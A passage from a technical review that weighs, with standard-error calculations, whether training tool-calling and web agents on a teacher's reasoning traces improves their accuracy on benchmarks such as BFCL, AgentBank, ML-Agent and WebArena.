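√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With 1,000 items and accuracy near 80%, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between the two models has a standard error of about 1.8. By the usual rule of two standard errors, a gap has to reach about 3.5 points before it counts as more than chance. If only 200 of the items require the student to work out a value, the standard error of the difference on that subset is 4 points.

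Researchers can compare two students more precisely when both answer the same items, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose the first student alone is right on 70 of the 1,000 items and the second alone on 40. The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation needs results for each item, which a table of average scores doesn't provide.

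Neither calculation includes variation between training runs. The same model trained twice on the same data, with the examples in a different order, will usually get different scores. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 point for each student, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.3. Averaging scores over more training runs will reduce this added error, which more test items can't do.

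On the real robot arm, the 17-point gain from writing thoughts has a standard error of about 6 points. The robot that learned from thoughts but ran without them gained 10 points, with a standard error of almost 7, so that gain could be chance. In simulation, the same approach gained 9 points with a standard error of about half a point, so that gain is much more certain, at least for the particular models that Chen and colleagues trained.

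In *BalanceSFT*, reweighting alone raised the multi-turn score by 3.4 points. BFCL's four multi-turn parts have 200 tasks each, so the standard error of that gain is about 2.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and the gain would not be convincing by itself. Reweighting raised the score in all eight comparisons the table allows, which is better evidence, although the smallest gain was only 0.15 points.

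## Accuracy of single calls with and without thoughts

Training on a teacher's thoughts has made at most a small difference to accuracy on single calls. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same base model twice while developing their Tool-N1 models, once with the thoughts and once without. On BFCL's single-turn requests, the model trained with thoughts got 82.71% right, compared with 81.47% for the model trained on calls alone.

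### The Tool-N1 fine-tuning comparison

The examples came from the single-turn part of ToolACE. For each request, Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to write a thought and then a call, and they kept the result only if the format and the call were both correct. This left 5,518 examples. One student learned to write R1's thought followed by the call, and the other learned to write only the call. Because R1 wrote its thoughts first, they could have influenced the calls that both students learned.

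Both students started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The paper doesn't give the model's size for this experiment, but most of its other experiments use the versions with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

The filter probably made the comparison easier for the bare-call student. The cleaned ToolACE data had 8,183 single-turn examples, so if R1 attempted all of them, the filter removed about a third. Some of those may have had faulty reference answers, but others were presumably hard requests, where a good thought would have helped most.

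The table gives the percentage of correct calls for each kind of training. The average counts the expert-written and Live parts equally.

| Training | Share of the examples | Expert-written | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare calls | half | 85.94 | 76.09 | 81.02 |
| Bare calls | all | 86.40 | 76.54 | 81.47 |
| R1's thoughts and calls | half | 86.40 | 76.61 | 81.50 |
| R1's thoughts and calls | all | 87.54 | 77.87 | 82.71 |
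| R1's thoughts and calls, then reinforcement learning | half for each stage | 88.19 | 78.16 | 83.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | half | 87.12 | 78.90 | 83.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | all | 88.23 | 78.24 | 83.24 |

With all the examples, thoughts raised the average by 1.24 points. On the Live part, they added 18 correct answers out of 1,351. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thoughts offer limited additional benefit in fine-tuning.

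Even this small gain could be chance. If the two students' results are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.6 points on the Live part and 1.4 on the 1,150 expert-written requests. For the average of the two parts, that gives

½ · √(1.6² + 1.4²) ≈ 1.1 points,

so the gap is only slightly larger than one standard error. The paper doesn't give results for each request, which a more precise comparison would need. If the students disagreed on one request in ten, the standard error would be about 0.7, and the gap would still fall just short of two standard errors. Differences between training runs would add to that.

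The gap has the same sign on both parts of the test and with both amounts of data, which is weak evidence that it is real. It was only 0.48 points with half the examples. On the training-aid view, it should have been larger with half the examples than with all of them, because thoughts should help most when examples are scarce, but differences this small are not strong evidence against that view.

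The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say that they used the same prompt for training, testing and collecting R1's thoughts. It includes an instruction to think before each call, and they mention no exception for the bare-call student. If there was none, that student would have learned to ignore the instruction and go straight to the call. If it still sometimes wrote its own thoughts in the test, the experiment partly compares R1's style of thought with Qwen's. The conflict between the prompt and the training examples may also have lowered the student's accuracy somewhat, in which case a prompt without the instruction could narrow the gap.

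The student may also have had little left to gain from copying R1. R1 scored 87.35% on the expert-written requests, almost the same as the student trained on its thoughts.

### Making the thought a condition of the reward

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in reinforcement learning, where no teacher supplies the thoughts. When they stopped requiring a thought for the reward, their 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 84.82% to 81.94%. Most of the loss was on the Live part, where the model got 56 fewer requests right.

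They also tried giving partial credit, worth 0.2 for the right format and in one version another 0.2 for the right function name.

| Reward | Expert-written | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, thought required | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| All or nothing, thought not required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |
| Partial credit for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Partial credit for format and function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |

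The first two rows differ by 4.14 points on Live, about 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that structured reasoning is crucial for reliable tool use.

The ablation removed only the requirement that the second model write a thought to earn its reward. The prompt still included the instruction to write one, and the model may have kept doing so. The paper doesn't report how often it did. If it usually wrote a thought, the drop must have a cause other than missing thoughts.

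The model in the last row still earned credit for writing a thought, but it got only five more Live requests right than the model with no such requirement. Changing the reward while keeping the thoughts therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as dropping the requirement. Zhang and colleagues think partial credit let the model earn reward without getting the whole call right. The paper gives only one score for each reward, and two runs with the same reward might have differed by a point or two.

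It isn't clear that the effect is larger in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. The average gaps are 2.88 and 1.24 points, respectively, and the difference of 1.64 points has a standard error of about 1.5.

### Copied thoughts and a model's own

There are still reasons to expect a model's own thoughts to be more useful than copied ones. Fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the teacher's words, whether or not they help it make the call, while reinforcement learning favours whatever the model wrote on its successful tries. Zhang and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which scores each response against the others for the same request:

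advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

In the main runs, the model wrote five responses to each request. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one has −0.82. Training then makes every token of the correct responses, including the thought, more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

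In the flight example, this would favour a thought that turns "Friday" into 2026-03-06 over one that turns it into 2026-03-07. It would also favour "I will now search for flights" whenever the call after it happened to be right. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce thoughts that suit the model, but it doesn't remove glosses. When all five responses are right, or all five are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

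A model can make calls that don't follow the plan in its own thought, as one output printed by Zhang and colleagues shows. A user asks for the total distance that a drone travels from (5, 7) to (10, 15) and then to (20, 25). In its thought, the model names the function it later uses and correctly plans to calculate the distance for each leg and add the two together. But it then makes three calls instead of two, each with one of the drone's positions as the argument. The calls return each position's distance from the origin, and the sum of those distances isn't the distance travelled.

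The scores are weak evidence that a model's own thoughts are better than R1's. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on R1's thoughts by 0.53 points with all 5,518 examples, which is half a standard error, and by 1.51 points with half the examples. Part of any advantage could come from the training method rather than the thoughts. Reinforcement learning accepts a correct call with its arguments in a different order, while fine-tuning penalizes it. Reinforcement learning also gives the model more practice, with five responses to each request on each of seven passes through the data, or 35 attempts per request. To separate these effects from the effect of the thoughts, researchers would have to run reinforcement learning on a model that writes only calls.

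Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, make a stronger claim against copied thoughts. They say a student trained on a reasoning model's long thoughts imitates cues such as "but wait" without really deliberating. Their direct evidence is one illustrated case, in which the student reads too much into an unsuitable tool and fails to reject it. They don't count how often this happens.

The table gives overall scores on the third version of BFCL for students trained on 4,000 examples with thoughts written by DeepSeek-R1 and for students trained by reinforcement learning. These scores are much lower than the single-turn scores above because they include multi-turn tasks.

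| Base model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on R1's thoughts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 |

The largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse after fine-tuning. That fits the idea that imitating the teacher's thoughts is harmful, but the other three models improved a great deal, and for Llama, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model overfitted, which can also happen when a model is trained on calls without thoughts. They didn't train any students that way, so the Qwen model might have lost just as much without the thoughts.

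A second set of student models learned from only 400 examples. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions have identical scores in six of the seven columns, which looks like a copying error, so it is best not to rely on those results.

For single calls, a short thought seems to be enough. Qian and colleagues also tested whether longer thoughts help, by adding a reward that grew with the length of the thought, up to 512 tokens. The overall score of the smallest Qwen model fell from 46.20 to 33.23 and that of the 3-billion-parameter one from 52.98 to 48.89, while Llama's rose slightly, from 44.10 to 44.98. The smallest model did worse mainly because it stopped turning down unsuitable tools, and its score on those tests fell from 56.44 to 4.52. Zhang and colleagues didn't reward length, and the thoughts of their 7-billion-parameter model stayed about the same length during training.

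### Function choice and argument values

The scores so far count a call as right only if the function and the arguments are both right. They are the product of two parts:

p(call right) = p(function right) × p(arguments right | function right).

A thought might improve only one part of a call, either the choice of tool or the argument values. Under the content view, thoughts should improve accuracy on values the model has to work out, such as the date in the flight example. A thought could also help the model choose between similar tools.

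The most detailed breakdown comes from an experiment without any training. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) varied how many tokens of thought existing models could write before a call. When a thought reached the limit, Qi cut it off and asked for the call. The test used 200 requests from BFCL's "Multiple" category, each with two to four functions to choose from. The results show how thoughts affect a model when it runs, but not what a student learns from them.

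The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as percentages of the 200 requests. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of calls with the right function that also had the right arguments.

| Tokens of thought | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No readable call | Arguments right, given the right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
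| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 | 69 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 67 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 60 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 | 49 |

A thought of 32 tokens raised accuracy by 20 points. With the thought, 60 requests changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, so the gain has a standard error of only about 4 points. All of the gain came from choosing the right function more often. Wrong arguments became more common overall, but only because more calls had the right function. Among those calls, the arguments were right about as often as they were without the thought.

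In one of Qi's examples, the task is to find the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. In a short thought, the model notes only that it can use Heron's formula, then calls a function named after it. The thought determines which function to call, though it works out no values and could be mistaken for a mere description of the call. Even "I will now search for flights" might do the same for a model that also had tools for checking a flight's status and changing a booking.

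Qi tested this idea with a template that makes the model begin its thought with the function name and then list the main arguments. With this template, the small model scored 64.0%, the same as with 32 tokens of free thought, and never called a nonexistent function. It scored higher, 71.5%, with 16 tokens of free thought, which is room for little more than one short sentence.

Long thoughts undid the gain, and with 256 tokens the model got fewer calls right than with no thought. On one request about the weather, it chose the right function after 32 tokens, but after 256 it called a nonexistent photosynthesis function. Choosing the wrong function caused at least part of the drop. When Qi forced the model to pick a function name from the list after 256 tokens of thought, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 58.0%.

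The larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, doesn't fit this account as well. Its accuracy rose 42 points, from 40.5% without a thought to 82.5% with 32 tokens of thought. Choices of the wrong function from the list fell from 16% to under 1%, which explains only about 15 points of the gain. The other 27 or so must come from better arguments or fewer unreadable calls, which the published figures don't separate. The claim that short thoughts help mainly with choosing the function therefore rests on the smaller model's results.

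Qi's baseline is also low. Zhang and colleagues report that the same 7-billion-parameter model, without further training, scores 94.5% on the "Multiple" category. In Qi's test, it scored less than half that without a thought and 84.5% at best. Qi's prompt or the way the program read the answers must have caused many failures on calls that the model can normally make. A short thought may help partly by making it easier for the model to handle that set-up. In a smaller test on 100 requests, repeating the format instructions before the call raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 41% to 48% with no thought and from 63% to 75% with 32 tokens of thought.

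Qi also tested Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its accuracy rose from 29.5% with no thought to 86.0% with 32 tokens of thought, then fell to 57.5% with 512. Short thoughts were best for all three models, but only the Qwen models did worse with long thoughts than with none.

*From Language to Action in Arabic* suggests that a student trained on bare calls, without even short thoughts, can make many errors in choosing the function, even though its training examples show which requests go with which tools. The paper's bare-call student, a 270-million-parameter model, learned from about 41,000 examples. In 48% of the cases in the error analysis, it called a wrong function or made up a call, compared with 20% in which only the arguments were wrong. For example, it confused weather forecasts with air quality, and bank transfers with currency conversion.

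The scores look much better for the version of this student that writes a thought first. The figures for calls without thoughts come from the model's Hugging Face page.

| | Bare calls | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 2,873 | 240 |
| Right function | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| Argument F1 | 57.3% | 100% |

F1 combines the share of expected arguments that a model supplies with the share of supplied arguments that were expected. For the bare-call student, it covers only the arguments' names, so a model could score 100% and still send the wrong date. If the score for the version with thoughts was calculated the same way, it doesn't measure whether the values are correct either.

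The two columns differ in test set and training as well as in thoughts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thoughts. The 240 requests were a separate, balanced selection and may have been easier. The version with thoughts started from the finished bare-call student and had three more passes through 12,000 examples, including extra ones in which the right response was to call no tool. The 34-point gap on function names is far too large to be chance, but the extra training or the choice of test requests could account for much of it. The perfect argument score from such a small model also suggests that the test may have been easy.

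A fair comparison would give a second copy of the bare-call student the same extra training without the thoughts, then test it and the version with thoughts on all 2,873 requests. A shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same problem, may provide this comparison. Featherless' model-hosting page *AISA AR FunctionCall Think* (2026) lists the version with thoughts as the baseline for a track on Arabic tool calling with reasoning.

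A literature search found no experiment that trains matched students with and without thoughts and reports the accuracy of their argument values separately, though one may exist. Dang and colleagues trained four base models with and without thoughts, but they had the thoughts written for calls that were already known. Zhang and colleagues could provide this comparison without training new models. They would only need to sort their two students' wrong calls by whether the function or an argument was wrong, then check the requests whose argument values have to be worked out.

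## Familiar tasks and unseen tasks

A student that has learned to search for flights may later have to use a hotel tool that isn't in its training data. Researchers call a test task held-in if the student trained on tasks of that kind, and held-out if it didn't. In AgentBank, the fullest comparison of the two, deleting the thoughts lowered students' scores by an average of 0.6 points on held-in tasks and 4.5 points on held-out ones. Later experiments also found that thoughts help on unseen tasks, but in one of them, thoughts helped just as clearly on familiar tasks.

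### The ReAct experiment

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made the earliest comparison in *ReAct*, the paper that introduced the now common format of alternating thoughts, actions and results. They trained students on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The students could search for a page, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish by submitting an answer. The answer is an argument of the finish call, and students often have to piece it together from several results.

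PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote the training trajectories after seeing six examples. Yao and colleagues kept 3,000 that reached the correct answer and used them to train smaller students, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters. They trained other students to write only the actions. Both groups trained for 4,000 steps. It is unclear from the paper whether the action-only students learned from the same trajectories with the thoughts deleted or from 3,000 others the teacher wrote without thoughts. In the second case, the tool calls in the training data would differ too.

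At both sizes, the students trained with thoughts did better. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores appear only in a bar chart without printed values. Yao and Cao (2022) reuse the chart in a blog post about *ReAct*. According to the text, the 62-billion-parameter student trained with thoughts beat PaLM-540B under every prompting method in the chart, so it got more than 29.4% of the questions right, PaLM-540B's best score. There is no such minimum for the students trained without thoughts.

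Training also reversed a ranking of the methods. When the two smaller models had only examples in the prompt, combining thoughts with actions gave worse results than any of the other three methods, including actions alone. Thoughts apparently helped only after the models had learned to write useful ones.

The experiment used HotpotQA questions for both training and testing, so it was a held-in test. *FireAct* (2023), a follow-up on training such agents, calls the experiment preliminary.

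### AgentBank's two groups of tests

Song and colleagues published AgentBank in October 2024, and the models they trained are now old. AgentBank's 16 tasks cover five areas: reasoning, maths, programming, websites and simulated physical tasks such as household chores. Many of the actions are tool calls, such as a Wikipedia search or a database query, and others are clicks on a web page or commands such as "open fridge".

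Song and colleagues tried to keep the kind of hard cases that the Tool-N1 filter may have removed. When GPT-4 failed at certain tasks, they gave it the right answer and had it try again. They used a search algorithm to find the best actions for some simulated physical tasks, and reformatted official solutions for other tasks. Most of the thoughts were written after the actions, which matters for the gloss view.

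The students trained on a mixture of 80% trajectories, 10% general conversations and 10% code. Nine tests used held-in tasks, and five used held-out tasks, which were new but came from the same five areas. For example, a student trained on database queries had to write Unix shell commands, and one trained on household chores had to carry out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The individual tests use different measures, including exact matches, success rates and partial credit.

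| Base model | Held-in, with thoughts | Held-in, without | Loss | Held-out, with thoughts | Held-out, without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.6 | 41.2 | 0.4 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2 | 45.5 | −0.3 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.4 | 43.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 | 31.8 | 4.3 |

Training without the teacher's thoughts lowers scores by an average of 0.6 points on held-in tasks and 4.5 points on held-out tasks. The held-out tests have between 100 and 460 items each, so each model's held-out drop has a standard error of about 2 points, if the results of the students trained with and without thoughts are independent. Llama-2's drop of 6.7 points is well beyond chance, Llama-3's is about two standard errors, and Mistral's could easily be due to chance.

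The held-in losses have a similar standard error, so thoughts may still add a point or two on familiar tasks. The difference between the two average losses is 3.9 points, with a standard error between 1.6 and 2.8, depending on how often the three models err on the same items. The evidence that thoughts helped on unseen tasks is stronger than the evidence that they helped more on unseen tasks than on familiar ones.

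Most of the improvement on unseen tasks didn't require training on thoughts. Llama-2-7B averaged 5.5 on the held-out tests before training, 22.8 after training on actions alone, and 29.5 after training on actions with thoughts. Actions alone therefore account for about 17 of the 24 points gained on the held-out tests, and for 35.0 of the 35.4 points gained on the held-in tests.

### Overfitting and its rivals

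These scores fit Song and colleagues' explanation that students trained without thoughts overfit the style of the familiar tasks. But the Llama-2 student trained without thoughts still quadrupled its held-out score, so any overfitting limited its improvement on unseen tasks without preventing it.

Training with thoughts doesn't always prevent this kind of overfitting. When Song and colleagues left general conversations out of the training mixture, the Llama-2 student trained with thoughts scored 23.1% instead of 47.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the trajectory format, which included the thoughts.

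Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar explanation more directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They trained students on 3,981 moves without thoughts, using prompts that always named the actions "up", "down", "left" and "right". Some test prompts instead named them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Success with the new names rose briefly during training, then fell to almost zero.

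To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the game, in which the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The students did about as well on this version as on the original task. They had evidently learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. Similarly, if every training example has an argument named "origin", a tool-calling student may keep writing "origin" when a new tool's description specifies "departure_airport".

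Thoughts were not needed to fix this. Lin and colleagues replaced the action names with random words that changed with each training example and were explained in the prompt. The students then learned to read the instructions. AgentBank's 16 tasks already provide some of this variety, and Song and colleagues found that students did better on held-out tasks when trained on more kinds of task.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, thoughts did help on harder versions of the same tasks, such as Sokoban with a larger grid or a second box. Students trained on moves alone got much worse as the puzzles grew, while those trained with thoughts held up much better. However, the moves in the two training sets may also have differed, because a search algorithm found those in the moves-only set, while a trained Qwen3-8B model wrote both the thoughts and the moves in the other.

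The lower held-out scores of AgentBank's students trained without thoughts could also come from the prompts. Each test prompt includes one worked example, and Song and colleagues say they ran their agents in the ReAct format, with a thought before each action. They don't say what format they used for the students trained without thoughts. If the example still contained thoughts, it didn't match the format those students were trained to write. This mismatch would do more harm on new tasks, where a student depends on the example, than on familiar ones, where it can rely on its training. Repeating the held-out tests with the thoughts deleted from the examples would test this explanation and would need no new training.

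A third possibility is that the students gained from writing thoughts during the test, whatever they had learned from them in training. Experiments on prompting show that this can happen on an unfamiliar task. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B two examples of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores that is also one of AgentBank's tasks. Across six prompts, the model's best result was winning 71% of 134 games when the examples included thoughts, and 45% when the thoughts were deleted from the same examples. Nobody had trained the model on the game, so overfitting can't explain the gap, and the format of the examples matched in each case.

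The gap also depended on what the thoughts contained, not only on the extra computation. When Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to the overall goal and the current subgoal, the best prompt won 53% of the games. This version left out thoughts about whether a subgoal was finished, what to do next and where an object was likely to be. A model looking for a desk lamp, for example, gains more from working out that lamps are usually on desks than from repeating its goal.

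PaLM-540B had seen only two such games, whereas AgentBank's students could learn from 3,554 ALFWorld trajectories. After that much training, a student may no longer need to write down where to look for a lamp. This would explain why thoughts made so little difference on the held-in tests, but AgentBank gives no results for individual tasks, so we can't check.

### ML-Agent

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a student model whose fine-tuning examples did match the output format required of each. The student, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, improves machine-learning programs by calling tools that read files, edit scripts and run them. Before each call, one version had to write a reflection on the last result, a research plan with its current status, a fact check and a thought. The other wrote only the call.

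The student was first fine-tuned on data from GPT-4o-mini, which had produced 10,000 trajectories on nine tasks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the student started from situations in those trajectories and proposed a single next step. The reward was negative if the step was invalid or caused an error, and otherwise depended on how much the step improved the program's results. The comparison covers the models after both stages.

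The table shows how much each model improved on the starting program, as a percentage of that program's score and averaged over eight attempts. The last column is in percentage points.

| Task | Group | With thoughts | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (cifar-10) | held-in | 33.80 | 13.03 | 20.77 |
| House prices | held-in | 6.77 | 5.68 | 1.09 |
| Language learners' essays | held-in | 13.47 | 9.88 | 3.59 |
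| Cleaning scanned documents | held-out | 52.38 | 28.66 | 23.72 |
| Leaf classification | held-out | 13.87 | 2.50 | 11.37 |
| Iceberg detection | held-out | 1.41 | −0.03 | 1.44 |
| Automated essay scoring | held-out | 1.91 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| Detecting insults | held-out | 1.74 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Identifying authors | held-out | 1.76 | −3.40 | 5.16 |
| Toxic comments | held-out | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
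| Matching patent phrases | held-out | 12.96 | 7.15 | 5.81 |
| Tabular data | held-out | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Liu, Chai and colleagues describe this as a comparison on 13 tasks, but their table has only 12. The missing task is probably whale identification, on which the model trained with thoughts made its largest improvement, 72.89%. They give no figure on that task for the model trained without them.

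AgentBank's pattern doesn't repeat here. On the three held-in tasks, the average improvement was 18.0% with thoughts and 9.5% without. On the nine held-out tasks, it was 9.6% with thoughts and 4.1% without. The gap was larger on the familiar tasks (8.5 points against 5.5), although thoughts helped slightly more on the unseen tasks in proportion. Cifar-10 accounts for four-fifths of the held-in gap, and document cleaning and leaf classification account for about 70% of the held-out gap. The median gaps are only 3.6 points for held-in tasks and 1.4 for held-out tasks.

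Results also varied a lot between attempts. On cifar-10, the paper reports a spread of 11.3 points for the model with thoughts. If that is a standard deviation, and the other model varied as much, the gap of 20.8 points has a standard error of 5.6. The 11.4-point gap on leaf classification has a standard error of 10.2 and could be due to chance. The model with thoughts did better in all 12 comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single gap. But all 12 come from the same pair of trained models, so one training run that happened to go well could affect every result.

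Fine-tuning alone probably did not produce the held-out gap. After fine-tuning, the main model, which writes thoughts, had improved by almost nothing on average on held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning on nine tasks raised that average improvement to about 16% when whale identification is included. Thoughts may have helped the model gain more from reinforcement learning, but testing this would require also comparing the versions with and without thoughts before that stage.

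Thoughts may have helped on familiar tasks partly because the work is open-ended. A student can learn from thousands of examples which drawer to open, but in machine learning the best next edit depends on the results of the last few experiments. The model keeps a record of those experiments in a plan that it updates at each step. Removing the plan removes that record along with the student's reasoning, and this matters more in trajectories of up to 15 steps than in AgentBank's, which average 3.9 turns. If this explanation is right, the benefit of thoughts depends on how much the student still has to work out at each step, which is usually more on unseen tasks but can also be substantial on familiar ones.

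### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Apart from work on web agents, a search for later experiments found none that directly repeat AgentBank's comparison, in which student models are trained on a teacher's trajectories with and without thoughts, then tested on familiar and unseen tasks. The most similar results come from reinforcement learning.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The environments were Sokoban, ALFWorld, an online shop and the simulated laboratory from AgentBank's held-out tests. The researchers ran every experiment three times. Thinking step by step in both training and testing didn't raise the model's scores in the training environment, but it played a key role in preserving performance in the others. In the researchers' early experiments, scores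 on unseen environments had fallen as training went on. The model developed its own thoughts instead of copying a teacher's, so the result supports AgentBank's pattern but doesn't confirm it for copied thoughts.

In the same study, training on Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's text and tasks look much more like the laboratory's. This counts against the overfitting explanation, because a student that had merely learned a style should do best where the style is most similar. On the other hand, adding a few irrelevant details to the model's training inputs improved its results elsewhere, much as random action names did for Lin and colleagues. This suggests that models do come to rely on surface features that never vary.

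In a simpler experiment, thoughts helped a lot when familiar steps were combined in unfamiliar ways. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trained models on chains of small operations, such as reversing or rotating a sequence. For some models, the training data included one of the operations only by itself, and the test then used it in chains of up to nine steps. The models that wrote out each step stayed accurate, while those that gave only the final result did consistently badly, whichever operation the training chains had left out.

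The paper attributes the failures to overfitting to accidental patterns in the data. Another possibility is that the model can't carry out nine operations in a row before it writes its answer, in which case it would fail even without overfitting. Agents that call tools face this problem less often, because each result comes back as text that the model can use in the next step. For example, when an agent searches for a flight and then a hotel, the dates and prices from the first search are already in the text when it starts the second.

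## Web and computer-use agents trained without thoughts or on shortened ones

Lù and Reddy found that deleting the teacher's thoughts erased about three quarters of a web agent's gain from training, and that cutting each thought to 500 characters erased all of it. Their experiment is the closest recent equivalent to AgentBank's comparison. But for agents that work from screenshots, thoughts help with planning and can make clicks less accurate.

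### The web-agent experiment

Lù and Reddy tested their students on WebArena, a set of tasks on privately hosted websites such as a forum, an online shop and a map. One task is to find the shop's most recent pending order. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and a text outline of the page, in which every button and field has an identifier. It responds with a call, usually to click one of these elements or type into one.

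The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 3,000 synthetic tasks on the same kinds of site. It then judged its own attempts and kept 2,322 successful trajectories, which averaged seven steps. Before each call, the teacher wrote a block of text about its strategy and usually a second block of step-by-step deliberation. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on four versions of these trajectories. They tested each student on 381 new tasks written by people.

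| Training | Success rate | Tasks completed (calculated) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 118 | – |
| Full thoughts | 41.5% | 158 | +10.5 |
| Thoughts deleted | 33.6% | 128 | +2.6 |
| Each block cut to 500 characters | 31.0% | 118 | 0.0 |
| Each block cut to 250 characters | 26.8% | 102 | −4.2 |

Deleting the thoughts removed 7.9 of the 10.5 points gained. If we treat the two runs as independent, this drop has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is about 2.3 standard errors. The paper lists only one random seed, but if training runs varied by a point each, the drop would still be 2.1 standard errors.

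The student trained without thoughts gained 2.6 points, less than one standard error, so it may have learned nothing useful. In AgentBank, by contrast, training on actions alone produced most of the improvement. One likely reason is that AgentBank's older base models could do very little before training, while Qwen3.5-9B could already operate a website.

Thoughts also appear to greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. Students trained with full thoughts scored 32.0% after 285 trajectories, 37.0% after 715 and 40.2% after 1,430. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, they would need roughly 380 trajectories to reach 33.6%, the score of students trained on 2,322 trajectories without thoughts.

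On single calls, the Tool-N1 students differed by only 1.24 points, but small differences can add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes seven steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A student that completes 41.5% of its tasks then gets

0.415^(1/7) ≈ 88.2%

of its steps right, and one that completes 33.6% gets 85.6% right. A gap of 2.6 points per step is enough to produce the gap of 7.9 points per task. Real agents can undo a wrong click, so this is only a rough guide, but the two experiments may disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

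WebArena tested the student on new tasks, but on sites familiar from its training. The student trained with full thoughts also gained 18.2 points on WorkArena's basic tasks, which use business software absent from its training data. Lù and Reddy report the thought-removal results only for WebArena, so it is unknown whether training on thoughts matters more for unfamiliar sites.

### Why shortened thoughts did worse than none

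The student trained on thoughts cut to 500 characters scored 2.6 points below the student trained without thoughts, a gap that could easily be chance. When thoughts were cut to 250 characters, the gap was 6.8 points, about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that cutting thoughts this short does more harm than removing them.

The median strategy block had 996 characters, so the 500-character limit removed at least half the text from about half of these blocks. The median deliberation block had 459 characters, so the same limit left most deliberation blocks intact. The 250-character limit shortened more than half of the blocks of each kind.

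Lù and Reddy blame the habit of stopping mid-thought, which the student learns from its training data. Another explanation, based on the content view, is that the end of a thought matters most because the teacher states its decision there, like the date in the flight example.

A missing decision explains why the student lost the benefit of the thoughts, but not why it did worse than a student trained without thoughts. The training loss may account for some of the extra harm. A 250-character block is about 60 tokens and a click takes far fewer, so most of the training was still on text that no longer led to the call. The student may also have learned to write cut-off thoughts in place of the complete ones it wrote before.

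Broken thoughts can sometimes help. When Qi cut off existing models' thoughts after 32 tokens, the models made better single calls than they did with no thought. But these models had not been trained on broken thoughts, and they had at most four functions to choose from. A decision about a web page may take longer to reach than a choice among four functions, which a model can make in its first few words.

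Training a student on only the last 250 characters of each block would show how much the end helps. But a good score wouldn't rule out Lù and Reddy's explanation, because these thoughts would no longer stop midway. A second student could learn from thoughts that end in a complete sentence but lack the sentence that states the decision. This student should do better than the students trained on cut thoughts if stopping midway causes the harm, and about as badly if the missing decision causes it.

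### A base model that already reasons

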